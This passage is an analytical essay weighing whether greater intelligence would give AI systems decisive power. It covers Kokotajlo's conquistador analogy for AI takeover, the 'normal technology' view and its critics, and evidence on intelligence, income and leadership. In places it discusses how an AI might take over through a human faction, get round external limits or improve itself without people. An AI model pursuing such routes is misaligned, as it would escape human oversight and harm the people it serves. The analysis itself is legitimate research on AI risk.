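Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with few resources, little knowledge of the place and only a modest advantage in technology and cunning. The conquistadors did so while also fighting among themselves. He thinks technology alone cannot explain their success, and doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that strategy and diplomacy explain the rest, because the Europeans had practised both in earlier conquests and their opponents had not.

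Matthew Barnett objected in the comments that the main cause was disease. Smallpox and other Old World diseases killed huge numbers of Native Americans, who had no immunity, and spared most Europeans. Before Pizarro arrived in Peru, an epidemic had killed the Inca emperor and his heir, which set off a civil war. Barnett also noted that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century. He cited estimates that smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years, and argued that a society with such losses hardly functions because its chain of command collapses.

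Kokotajlo gave several answers, starting with the fact that disease played no part in Afonso's success. Cortés had already captured the emperor and found allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs. And even if disease removed nine-tenths of an empire's strength, a force facing an empire 10,000 times its size would still have defeated the equivalent of one 1,000 times its size. The last answer works only if strength falls in proportion to population, which Barnett denied. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew that caveat after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he confirmed that his overall opinion had not changed. Afonso's case is his best evidence against the disease explanation, but it is the least like a takeover, since Afonso held ports and did not try to rule the empires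 behind them.

Local allies complicate the argument more than disease does. By the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. The two sides were roughly equal in size, and Spaniards made up at most about one in eighty of the winning side. Many of the allies had resented Aztec rule before Cortés arrived. Kokotajlo thinks this strengthens the parallel with AI. An AI might also win through a human faction that took its advice, and end up ruling that faction, as the Spanish later broke their treaties and ruled their allies. But the same facts also fit the social-power view, because the Spaniards won by directing other people's armies and using existing hatreds. They also arrived as representatives of a distant king, which Kokotajlo thinks may have been crucial in getting them an audience.

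The cases also don't isolate the effect of intelligence. Nobody has shown that Cortés had more cognitive ability than the Aztec leaders, and Kokotajlo credits him with better weapons and more relevant experience. Kokotajlo suggests that perhaps an AI's intelligence advantage would give it "the same benefits as an experience advantage". The conquests are good evidence that a small group can gain power far out of proportion to its initial resources when its opponents are divided and misjudge it. They are evidence that superintelligence would bring decisive power only if we also assume that an AI could gain through reasoning what the conquistadors gained through decades of practice.

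## The view that AI is a normal technology

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology that, like electricity, will take decades to change the world. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it was when they wrote, so they do not use "normal" to mean minor. They object to treating AI as a separate species that shapes history by itself. They also doubt that a system could gain by reasoning what others have gained through decades of practice.

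"AI as Normal Technology" describes present AI, predicts the foreseeable future and recommends how people should treat AI. Its prediction is an estimate of the median outcome, given without probabilities. The essay doesn't cover what might come after the world of advanced AI it describes, because Narayanan and Kapoor think such forecasts would be as futile as trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Because the essay is also a recommendation, some of its statements about what AI will not do are partly statements about what people should not let it do.

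### From intelligence to power

Narayanan and Kapoor reject a single scale of intelligence for all species. They also argue that we should measure power rather than intelligence, because people worry about what AI might do to the world.

Like Chapman, "AI as Normal Technology" credits the growth of human power to knowledge and technology, not to better brains. It says that modern people, who can alter the planet's climate, are in a sense "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. It also argues that because AI is one more technology, better AI makes people more capable. It concludes that AI should be compared with people who use AI, whose abilities grow as the technology improves.

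The history only partly supports this conclusion. Tools have multiplied the power of whoever controlled them, sometimes at the expense of others, as firearms did. Earlier tools also could not make their own plans. Whether AI adds to human power or competes with it therefore depends on whether people continue to direct it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is the real issue. They describe the fear of losing control as a two-step process in which AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and that power then leads to a loss of human control. Since they expect capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, they think people must prevent one of the two steps. Supporters of the superintelligence view doubt that anyone can stop very capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, or making AI systems act in line with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would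 instead limit the power of capable systems through restricted access, monitoring and similar measures.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that few important tasks resemble chess, where fast calculation is so valuable that a human working with a program can hardly do better than play its moves. When a task does require superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and people control the whole. They believe that in many other areas chance limits how well anyone can do, and that humans are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

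### From methods to adoption

The essay's other main argument concerns the time between a technical advance and its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, which produces new AI methods, from innovation, which turns methods into products. People and firms then decide whether to adopt the products, and diffusion is the wider spread of their use. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they later split diffusion into an early period, in which individual users learn and adjust, and a later one, in which organisations and laws change. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give an example of each stage.

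| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | large language models | the cost of computing power; researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | an AI code editor | unreliable performance; know-how that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | individuals creating simple apps using AI | habits; the time people need to learn |
| Adaptation | extreme personalization | laws, the structure of firms and the need for many parties to agree |

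Fast progress at one stage may not carry over to the next. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar cycle, in which a better car could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data for the next improvement. Their cycle took more than two decades, because a crash does far more harm than a lost game and developers had to make the cars safe enough before each expansion.

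Tests can also give a false impression of how well a product will work. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could appear to predict sepsis that doctors already suspected.

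Narayanan and Kapoor take their main example of slow adaptation from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Firms had to find the best arrangement by experimenting, because nobody could have worked it out from the physics of electricity.

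A bottleneck limits the value of greater ability. In his machine learning conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) divided software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering and maintaining the product. He put the coding at perhaps a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, a project would still take two-thirds as long as before, making it only 1.5 times as fast. An even better coding system would not speed it up further. AI might also speed up the other two-thirds, but Narayanan says they have so far not shrunk and may even be growing, because when code is easier to produce, people have more to specify, check and maintain.

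*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative. The scenario in *AI 2027* depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology well and already use their own latest models, so a hospital's caution is weak evidence of how they will behave.

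This objection is strong on the question of who gains power, but weaker on how soon the whole economy changes. A state could become much more powerful by using AI in its army and intelligence services while its hospitals and courts hardly changed. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that it involves secret capabilities and needs a separate study. Their conclusions about slow adoption therefore don't cover one of the three groups that matter most to their opponents.

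In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument about jobs relies on slow adoption. Their argument about misuse does not, because an attacker need not wait for organisations to change how they work. The danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders benefit more from a given capability, and on how well society has prepared. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that tried to gain power against its users' wishes. It would need money, access and helpers, but it would not need organisations such as hospitals to reorganise. The chain from methods to adoption therefore explains why AI's benefits may come slowly much better than it explains why a hostile system would be weak.

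### Limits outside the system

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position more briefly. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and that people can influence the result at many points along the way. They also argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, outside the system, which cannot remove them by improving its own technical design.

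News about a model's abilities should therefore do little to change anyone's mind about the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted slow effects even if capabilities advanced rapidly, so they found it strange that interest in their essay rose when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. A weak model did not support their view, and a breakthrough the next day would not have counted against it. One of their examples of an external limit is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. Everyone can see the harm the delay causes, but the obstacles lie in the institutions that would have to change.

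In terms of the relation between cognitive ability and power, their position is that power levels off as ability rises, at a height that depends on people and circumstances. To reach that conclusion from the existence of external limits, they need further assumptions:

- AI systems cannot move the limits by acting on the people and institutions that maintain them.
- People who work with AI remain a match for AI that works without them.
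- Either cautious users set the pace of adoption, or governments can restrain reckless ones in time.
- Few of the tasks that confer power are like chess, with a great deal to gain from calculation beyond the human level.
- Developers cannot build the most capable systems in a laboratory, without long experience of the world.
- People continue to choose not to hand AI systems control over important decisions.

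The first assumption is open to doubt because "external" covers very different kinds of limits. A drug trial may take five years because researchers need to observe patients for that long, while a building permit may take five years because officials are slow. Both delays are external to the AI, but it could shorten the wait for a permit by hiring lawyers, persuading the officials or finding a site with fewer rules. None of these would shorten the time needed to observe patients. The AI Futures Project expects companies with superintelligence to use it to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an AI can't remove external limits just by redesigning itself, but it could remove some of them by other means.

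Some limits that they treat as external depend partly on the system's design. Reliability tops the list of barriers in Narayanan's keynote, and his team has tried to measure it separately from capability. Suppose an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, completes 70% of its tasks. A company can safely give it those tasks if they are always the same ones, but can't trust it with any task if each has a 30% chance of failure. The team tested this kind of consistency, as well as whether agents cope with small changes, detect their own failures, and avoid irreversible damage. Over about two years of new models, capability rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points, which is evidence that capability can improve without a matching gain in reliability. But reliability is a property of the agent, and developers who improve it may also persuade regulators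 and customers to let the agent do more.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that external limits are permanent. In November 2026 they helped to launch a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). In the announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticize people who treat a bottleneck such as clinical trials as the end of the discussion. They want to know whether computer simulations or changes in regulation could make drug testing faster. They also reject technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove all bottlenecks and transform society by itself. They think that bottlenecks can shift, but that institutions have to do much of the work.

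### The charge that superintelligence is incoherent

Narayanan and Kapoor also criticize the concept of superintelligence. They call it "incoherent as usually conceptualized" in the essay, and incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, in the guide. Their reasons are that intelligence has no single scale and that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who are using AI.

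The AI Futures Project answers the first reason with a parody, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* (2017), in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues used the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size is not well defined either. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another. Weight fails as a measure because a hot air balloon would seem to have negative size, and mass fails because a black hole a millimetre across can have the mass of a planet. Perhaps a person standing on a train is larger than either the person or the train. A jumbo jet is still larger than a human, despite these problems with defining size.

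On intelligence, the AI Futures Project replies that Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, even if there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Einstein. It argues that nobody could make good predictions about Mozart or the tree shrew without knowing which was smarter. The group thinks a sufficiently advanced AI would be so far ahead of humans that doubts about how to compare them would no longer matter.

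This is a good answer to the objection about scales. A vague concept can still have clear cases, and the usual definition of superintelligence doesn't need a single scale, because observers could check each cognitive domain separately. If a system is far ahead of humans in all of them, nobody has to decide how to weigh mathematics against music.

However, comparing AI and humans domain by domain only ranks them and doesn't measure how far apart they are overall. Supporters of the superintelligence view often rely on the size of that gap too, for instance when they suggest that AI will be to humans as humans are to mice. A lead in every domain doesn't establish that. The objection also still applies to systems that may be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

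The parody also provides no evidence about power. A jumbo jet is larger, faster and stronger than its pilots, but it goes where they steer it. A jet makes no plans, and an AI that planned better than its operators might be harder to steer. But that is a claim about what planning ability can do in the world, and the fact that sizes can be compared doesn't support it.

The second reason, that AI cannot be more intelligent than people who use AI, is partly true by definition. Someone who can consult a system can always copy its answers, so the pair should do at least as well as the system alone. But this may mean little. In chess, by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, the human in the pair contributes almost nothing. The person can still choose the pair's moves but no longer has a reason to overrule the system. The argument also assumes that the system is helping. If an AI worked against people,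 they would have to rely on other AI systems, which might be weaker or might side with it. It would then make sense to compare the AI with people using those other systems, and the AI could be more intelligent.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in the reply that evolution had no reason to bring human abilities to the highest level possible. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this misses the point, because they never tied human ability to biology. They ask whether Alexander thinks they expect a time traveller from the savanna to predict elections. They claim that in forecasting, trained teams with fairly simple tools can get almost everything out of the available evidence, and that better data and AI research could improve those teams further. This is a clear prediction that could turn out to be wrong, so it gives no reason to call superintelligence incoherent.

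The charge mostly fails if taken literally. It is still sensible to warn against inferring "more powerful" from "more intelligent" without an argument, and the empirical claim that AI alone will not get far ahead of people who use AI also remains. The AI Futures Project isn't sure the dispute over the word matters much, since Narayanan and Kapoor agree that dangerously capable systems are worth discussing.

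### The joint statement

In July 2025 members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought together Narayanan and Kapoor with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had helped write *AI 2027*, to write down what they agreed on. They published the result in Asterisk that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

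The statement defines strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt to new situations, act autonomously and coordinate with other AI systems at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They expect that when AI takes over one task, people will usually be able to move to another, and some other part of the process will become the bottleneck. They expect the same even in AI research, where automating part of the work would speed up progress but not dramatically. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* side adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI.

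Both sides also agree that things "would not be normal at all" if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade. Such a system would be better than people at moving to new tasks, so people could no longer count on doing whatever AI had not yet automated. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. If strong AGI came more gradually, they think the view might still help, but they are unwilling to predict where that process would end.

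This second agreement is a limited concession, because strong AGI is defined as a system that is good at working in the real world as well as at reasoning, and that people have actually deployed. The two sides therefore agree that a system with all these abilities, in wide use, would be extraordinarily important, but they have not agreed that cognitive ability alone would bring power.

The two groups disagree about how strong AGI could come about. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, which can happen largely inside AI companies. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that it will require a long cycle of use and correction in the world, and that nobody will build it in the laboratory, for example by making language models bigger. They expected people to outperform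 the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor call strong AGI a joint property of a system and its environment. This can be read as a claim about terminology. A model might know all of the law and still be unable to do a lawyer's job at a firm that keeps its records on paper and its most important knowledge in the partners' heads. If the model counts as strong AGI only once the firm has adapted to it, no laboratory could produce strong AGI alone, but only by definition. A laboratory could still produce a system that learned any job in a few weeks, as a gifted new employee might, and the practical consequences would be much the same as if that system counted as strong AGI.

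The other, more important reading is that the skills needed for most work can come only from long experience of that work, which AI systems can't gain quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons for this in their 2025 essay. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten and differs from one organisation to the next. Privacy rules prevent systems from pooling what they learn. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, which societies will rightly limit.

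The AI Futures Project replies that the amount of experience a learner needs is not fixed. Self-driving cars took decades, but some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. If people can learn from so little data, future AI systems may be able to as well, and nothing suggests that the human level is the limit. AI systems also have a lot of experience to learn from, since ChatGPT alone takes part in a few hundred million conversations a day.

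The comparison with teenagers somewhat overstates how quickly people learn, because a learner driver has already spent sixteen years finding out how objects and people move. But it does undermine any argument that AI must always need decades of practice because self-driving cars did. It is less effective against the argument that the data itself can be slow to obtain. A more efficient learner gets more from each observation but may still have to wait for it, as when a new policy takes years to affect an economy. The disagreement is therefore over how many of the skills that matter involve such waits, and the joint statement offers no evidence on that.

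The signatories did agree that benchmark scores would not settle the matter. They expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor consider benchmarks a poor guide to whether AI can do a job, while *AI 2027* assumes a smaller gap between scores and job performance and treats some tests of AI research skills as important evidence. Both sides hope to develop better measures.

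### Recursive self-improvement and the argument in 2026

Alexander was surprised that the original essay said so little about recursive self-improvement. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they do not expect it to lead to superintelligence, because a better design would not remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. This concession fits awkwardly with their argument, because if the limits really are external, success inside a laboratory should make little difference to them. By treating recursive self-improvement as evidence against their view, they allow that a much better AI might find ways past those limits.

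In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that the normal technology framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He then distinguished four achievements that people tend to confuse: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence. In his view, none implies any of the others.

He thinks today's models are already good enough to transform the economy, once people have spent a couple of decades removing the barriers to their use. But superintelligence would face obstacles that no laboratory can remove, such as clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years, and the weather, which chaos theory makes impossible to predict precisely a year ahead. Self-improvement could mean almost anything from a program that tests small changes to a model and keeps those that work, to one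 that replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of AI researchers worldwide.

The four achievements are different, but Narayanan's claim that they are independent works best for the weaker kinds of self-improvement. The strongest kind would bring some of the other achievements much closer, because a system that could replace the creativity of the world's AI researchers would already have much of what he thinks humanlike AI lacks.

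He expects the weaker kinds mainly because AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers. Programs can easily test whether a model has become faster or cheaper to run, but creativity has no clear test. To study this gap, he and his colleagues gave AI agents a few thousand dollars each and a research problem from a machine learning paper that was finished but not yet public. The agents could not look up the answer, and the judges had already thought about the problem for months. Kapoor and colleagues report that the expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The result is direct evidence of how AI agents perform at open-ended research, but it covers only the agents of the time, and the team plans to repeat the test as models improve.

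Patel, who defends the social-power view, reaches the opposite conclusion about what a laboratory can achieve. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that three months earlier he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. After seeing how fast AI advanced in fields with checkable answers, he now expects it to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most. He thinks automated research will then compress so much progress into one year that AI will equal the best human experts in every field by 2030. This forecast is compatible with the view that power comes mainly from authority and cooperation, because it concerns AI's expertise and leaves open what AI could make people do.

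Patel also cites a study of progress at the AI company Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as would previously have taken two. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the study and withheld the most useful evidence from the published version. The estimate supports the view that AI is speeding up the development of AI methods. This alone doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who said in 2025 that their argument would hold however fast methods improved. But it makes it more urgent to know how much AI needs to learn from the world, because methods may soon improve as far as they can without that learning.

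In September 2026, commenting on a chart of how much work Anthropic had automated, Narayanan predicted that automating every task in most cognitive jobs would still cause no sudden break, because people would do the essential but hard-to-specify work between the tasks. He welcomes this human bottleneck because it gives people regular chances to oversee the process. But he thinks "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI improves AI without people, could end this arrangement, and he suggests regulating it. He approves of OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. A company could remove the bottleneck simply by deciding to do without the people, and it would have a motive to do so if human oversight slowed it down and its competitors had already dropped theirs.

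## The view that power comes from authority, trust and cooperation

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why institutions may slow AI down, but they say little about why some people have so much more power than others, which is the subject of Patel's May 2026 essay. Patel begins by noting that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals would make Stalin a supreme genius. He grants that leaders such as Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin are competent and clever, but argues that people who talk about superintelligence are not picturing a more extreme Trump.

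### Patel's argument

If intelligence instead means abstract reasoning, the most powerful people do not have the most of it. Physicists, for example, do not run the world. Patel suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this kind of intelligence than with height. He thinks people overlook this because their intuitions come from games that isolate and reward strategic reasoning, such as Go and Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal. Every Diplomacy player starts with an army that obeys orders, which most people in the real world do not have.

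Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. A US president can send troops abroad because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate, and soldiers, officials and taxpayers cooperate with it. Presidents lose most of that power when they leave office, even though they are just as intelligent as before.

This view explains the power of an office better than it explains who gets the office. Stalin, a cobbler's son, became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922 and used his control over appointments to fill the party with people who owed him their jobs. Luck and ruthlessness helped him, but so did planning ahead and judging people well, which are cognitive abilities even if no test of abstract reasoning measures them. A ruler's power can come directly from authority that some kind of intelligence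 helped to win.

Patel accepts that an AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he thinks people confuse an AI that seeks power with one that is superintelligent in science and technology. Companies currently make AI smarter by training it on particular valuable tasks such as coding, and he doubts that this makes it much more powerful. His argument is about present training methods, so it would be much weaker if developers began to train systems at length on negotiating, managing staff and running campaigns.

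Patel still expects AI to be powerful. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outthinking everyone. He draws a parallel with Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Britain had many people like Trevithick in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and Patel thinks this helped it build a global empire.

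A firm that predicted demand, designed products and planned supplies far better than its rivals would be outthinking them as well as outcompeting them. The more important part of Patel's forecast is that many such firms would exist and would win customers instead of seizing control. An automated firm would still need courts to enforce its contracts, and its owners could sell or close it. How long this remained true would depend on how much authority people handed over to the firms.

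### AI as a social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell also looks for power in the relations among people. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, an essay in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, he compares large language models with markets, bureaucracies and electoral democracy. He draws on Herbert Simon, a scholar of economics, political science and computer science, who argued that people can process only a little information in their heads and so rely on outside arrangements to process the rest. In a market, a baker who sees the price of flour rise will use less of it, without needing to know whether the cause was a drought or a war. A bureaucracy similarly reduces millions of lives to categories that officials can act on. Farrell and his co-authors think that language models do something comparable for written and visual culture, by condensing a vast amount of it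 into a form that people can use.

Markets and bureaucracies have enormous power over people without being intelligent in the way a person is. A market can put a whole town out of work without anyone deciding that it should. The "Singularity" is the supposed future moment when machines surpass people and history becomes impossible to predict. Farrell borrows the statistician Cosma Shalizi's suggestion that it has already happened, in the Industrial Revolution, when technology grew in ways nobody could foresee and huge impersonal systems came to govern much of daily life. Farrell thinks this transformation is still going on and that AI is its latest stage. He therefore rejects both *AI 2027* and the normal technology view, though he finds the second closer to his own. He argues that new technologies spread slowly because they require social changes, and people fight over which changes to make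 and who should benefit.

Farrell's comparison is good evidence that great power does not require great individual intelligence, but much weaker evidence about whether great intelligence would bring power. Markets and bureaucracies consist of people, who can strike, vote or refuse to comply, and Shalizi speaks of these institutions' "drives" because words such as "purpose" seem too human. An AI agent that makes plans and pursues them for months is different, and it could use markets and bureaucracies as a person does. Simon's argument begins with the limits of human minds, so a system that could process far more information might depend less on prices and officials. However, much of the relevant information is local, and someone would still have to collect it.

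### Intelligence and income

Researchers have measured how closely intelligence is related to moderate kinds of power, such as a high income or public office. Macmillan's textbook figure *Smart and rich?* shows a typical result. Jay Zagorsky followed 7,403 Americans for 25 years and found a correlation of 0.30 between their intelligence scores and their later income, where 0 would mean no straight-line relation and 1 a perfect one. Test scores can therefore account for 9% of the variation in income (0.30 squared).

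A modest correlation can accompany a substantial effect on pay. Researchers usually report this effect per standard deviation, which is 15 points on most IQ tests. Someone one standard deviation above average scores higher than about 84% of people. *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?* compares two groups of Americans at age 29. One standard deviation more cognitive ability went with 8% more income in the group who were at high school in 1960, and with 34% more in the group who were young in 1979. Adjusting for their families' social and economic status changed these figures only slightly, so privileged parents do not explain most of the link.

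Education explains more of the link between intelligence and income. In the older American group, ability made no further difference to income once the analysis took schooling into account. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* reviews estimates of how much each IQ point adds to earnings, which economists made to put a price on the harm from lead poisoning. The estimates range from about 1% to 2.4%, and in one of them education accounts for 72% of the gain. Clever people earn more partly because schools certify their ability and employers trust the certificates. An AI system cannot gain income this way unless institutions allow it, so even the causal effect of intelligence on income depends on a kind of recognition that an AI might lack.

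### Chief executives and politicians

Better evidence about powerful people comes from Sweden, where the military used to test nearly every man at about the age of 18. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, uses the results for 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom later ran companies. The cognitive test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed each man and scored his noncognitive ability, which includes emotional stability, initiative and willingness to take responsibility. The table shows where the median chief executive of a large company (more than $1.3 billion in assets) ranked in the population.

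| Measure | Share of the population below the median large-company chief executive |
|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 83% |
| Noncognitive ability | 92% |
| Height | 74% |
| All three combined | 95% |
| Income | 99.9% |

Adams and colleagues combined the traits by weighting each according to how well it predicted who became a chief executive. Noncognitive ability received 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. An extra centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point. Patel's guess about height is therefore wrong for chief executives, though he was writing about more extreme power.

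The evidence supports his broader point better. Fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5% for cognitive ability. For every large-company chief executive, there were more than 100 men in management who had a better combination of traits than the median such executive but had not reached that position. The three traits together explain only about a tenth of the pay gap between large-company chief executives and the rest of the population. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top.

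Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, found something similar in politics. They linked the test results of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1980 to records of everyone who stood for municipal or national office. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the cognitive test, and members of parliament about 0.84. Scores rose at each step from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Family background does not explain most of this, because the gap in scores between elected politicians and their siblings was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population.

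In Sweden, people in several less powerful occupations had higher cognitive scores on average. Doctors scored highest in the comparison, followed by academic economists and political scientists. The academics scored among the lowest on leadership, which psychologists judged by interview.

A score 0.84 standard deviations above average is higher than about 80% of people's scores. If Sweden had chosen its 349 members of parliament from about seven million voters strictly by test score, the lowest-scoring member would have been nearly four standard deviations above average. Political parties and voters evidently prefer cleverer candidates, but they also give a lot of weight to other things.

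### Whether ability levels off among top earners

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the scores of 59,000 men on the same Swedish tests with their wages around the age of 40. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then stayed flat, at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as those in the top 2% to 3% (Linköping University, 2023).

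The flat line might come from the test, which scores men from 1 to 9 and gives roughly the top 4% a 9. It therefore doesn't distinguish the most able men in the country from the rest of that 4%. If the highest earners included many exceptional men, their average score would understate their ability.

*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023) makes this explanation unlikely. The Finnish military also uses a nine-point scale, but in Finland average ability keeps rising with earnings, and rises faster near the top. A much finer score produced almost the same curve. Terviö also looked at the share of men who scored 9. Men whose ability exceeds the top of the scale still receive a 9, so if the ceiling were hiding a rise in ability, we would expect that share to grow among the highest earners. In Finland it does, reaching 29% in the top 1%. In Sweden it levels off above the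 90th percentile of earnings and falls steeply above the 97th.

Terviö could not explain why the countries differ. One possible explanation is that successful business owners take much of their income as returns on capital, which wage records miss. Terviö, Bratsberg and Rogeberg later compared more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. They found that the relationship is steepest at the top in both countries, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). The Swedish plateau therefore looks like an exception, or a result of how Sweden records earnings.

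The studies agree more closely on how able the top earners are. In Finland and Norway, the top 1% scored about one standard deviation above men with median earnings, and the Swedish plateau is at about the same level. That score is not rare, since about one person in six reaches it. None of the studies covers the extremes of wealth or power. The Finnish data assign the same wage to everyone in the top 1% each year, so they cannot show whether ability matters within that group.

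Even a true plateau would not show that extra ability stops helping. Suppose that 100 people out of 10,000 are exceptionally able and each has a 5% chance of reaching the top, while each of the other 9,900 has a 0.2% chance. About five exceptional people and 20 ordinary ones will get there, so four-fifths of those at the top will be ordinary, although exceptional ability made success 25 times as likely. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely, so early luck can carry moderately skilled people to the very top. There are so many moderately skilled people that the most successful group can have less skill on average than the group below it.

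This weakens the argument from the ordinary intellect of rulers. Knowing how clever powerful people are doesn't tell us how much power a person would gain by being cleverer, which is the relevant question for AI. Terviö also calculated how earnings vary with test scores. Average earnings rise across the whole range of scores, slightly faster at the top, so there is no sign that the returns to intelligence run out within the range these tests cover. Men in the top 1% of scores were among the top 1% of wage earners in 11% of the years for which he had their wages.

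### Individuals and nations

Patel also relies on a contrast between individuals and countries that the economist Garett Jones set out in *Hive Mind* (2015). Jones argues that a person's IQ has only a modest effect on their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly related to its prosperity. In work with the psychologist W. Joel Schneider, he found that one additional IQ point is associated with about 1% higher wages for an individual but roughly 6% higher output per person for a country. He explains the difference by arguing that intelligence benefits other people, because groups with higher scores save and cooperate more and can build things that need many skilled people at once. As part of his evidence, Jones pooled results from repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments at US universities. In this game, both players do better if they cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. Students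 cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, a US college admission test.

The national data are much weaker than the Swedish records. They go back largely to a collection by the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, who in 2002 had test results for 81 countries and estimated the figures for more than 100 others from neighbouring countries. Many of the samples were small or unrepresentative. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa in 2010 and put the average at about 82; Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. An error of that size in the figures for poor countries can greatly distort a comparison with rich ones.

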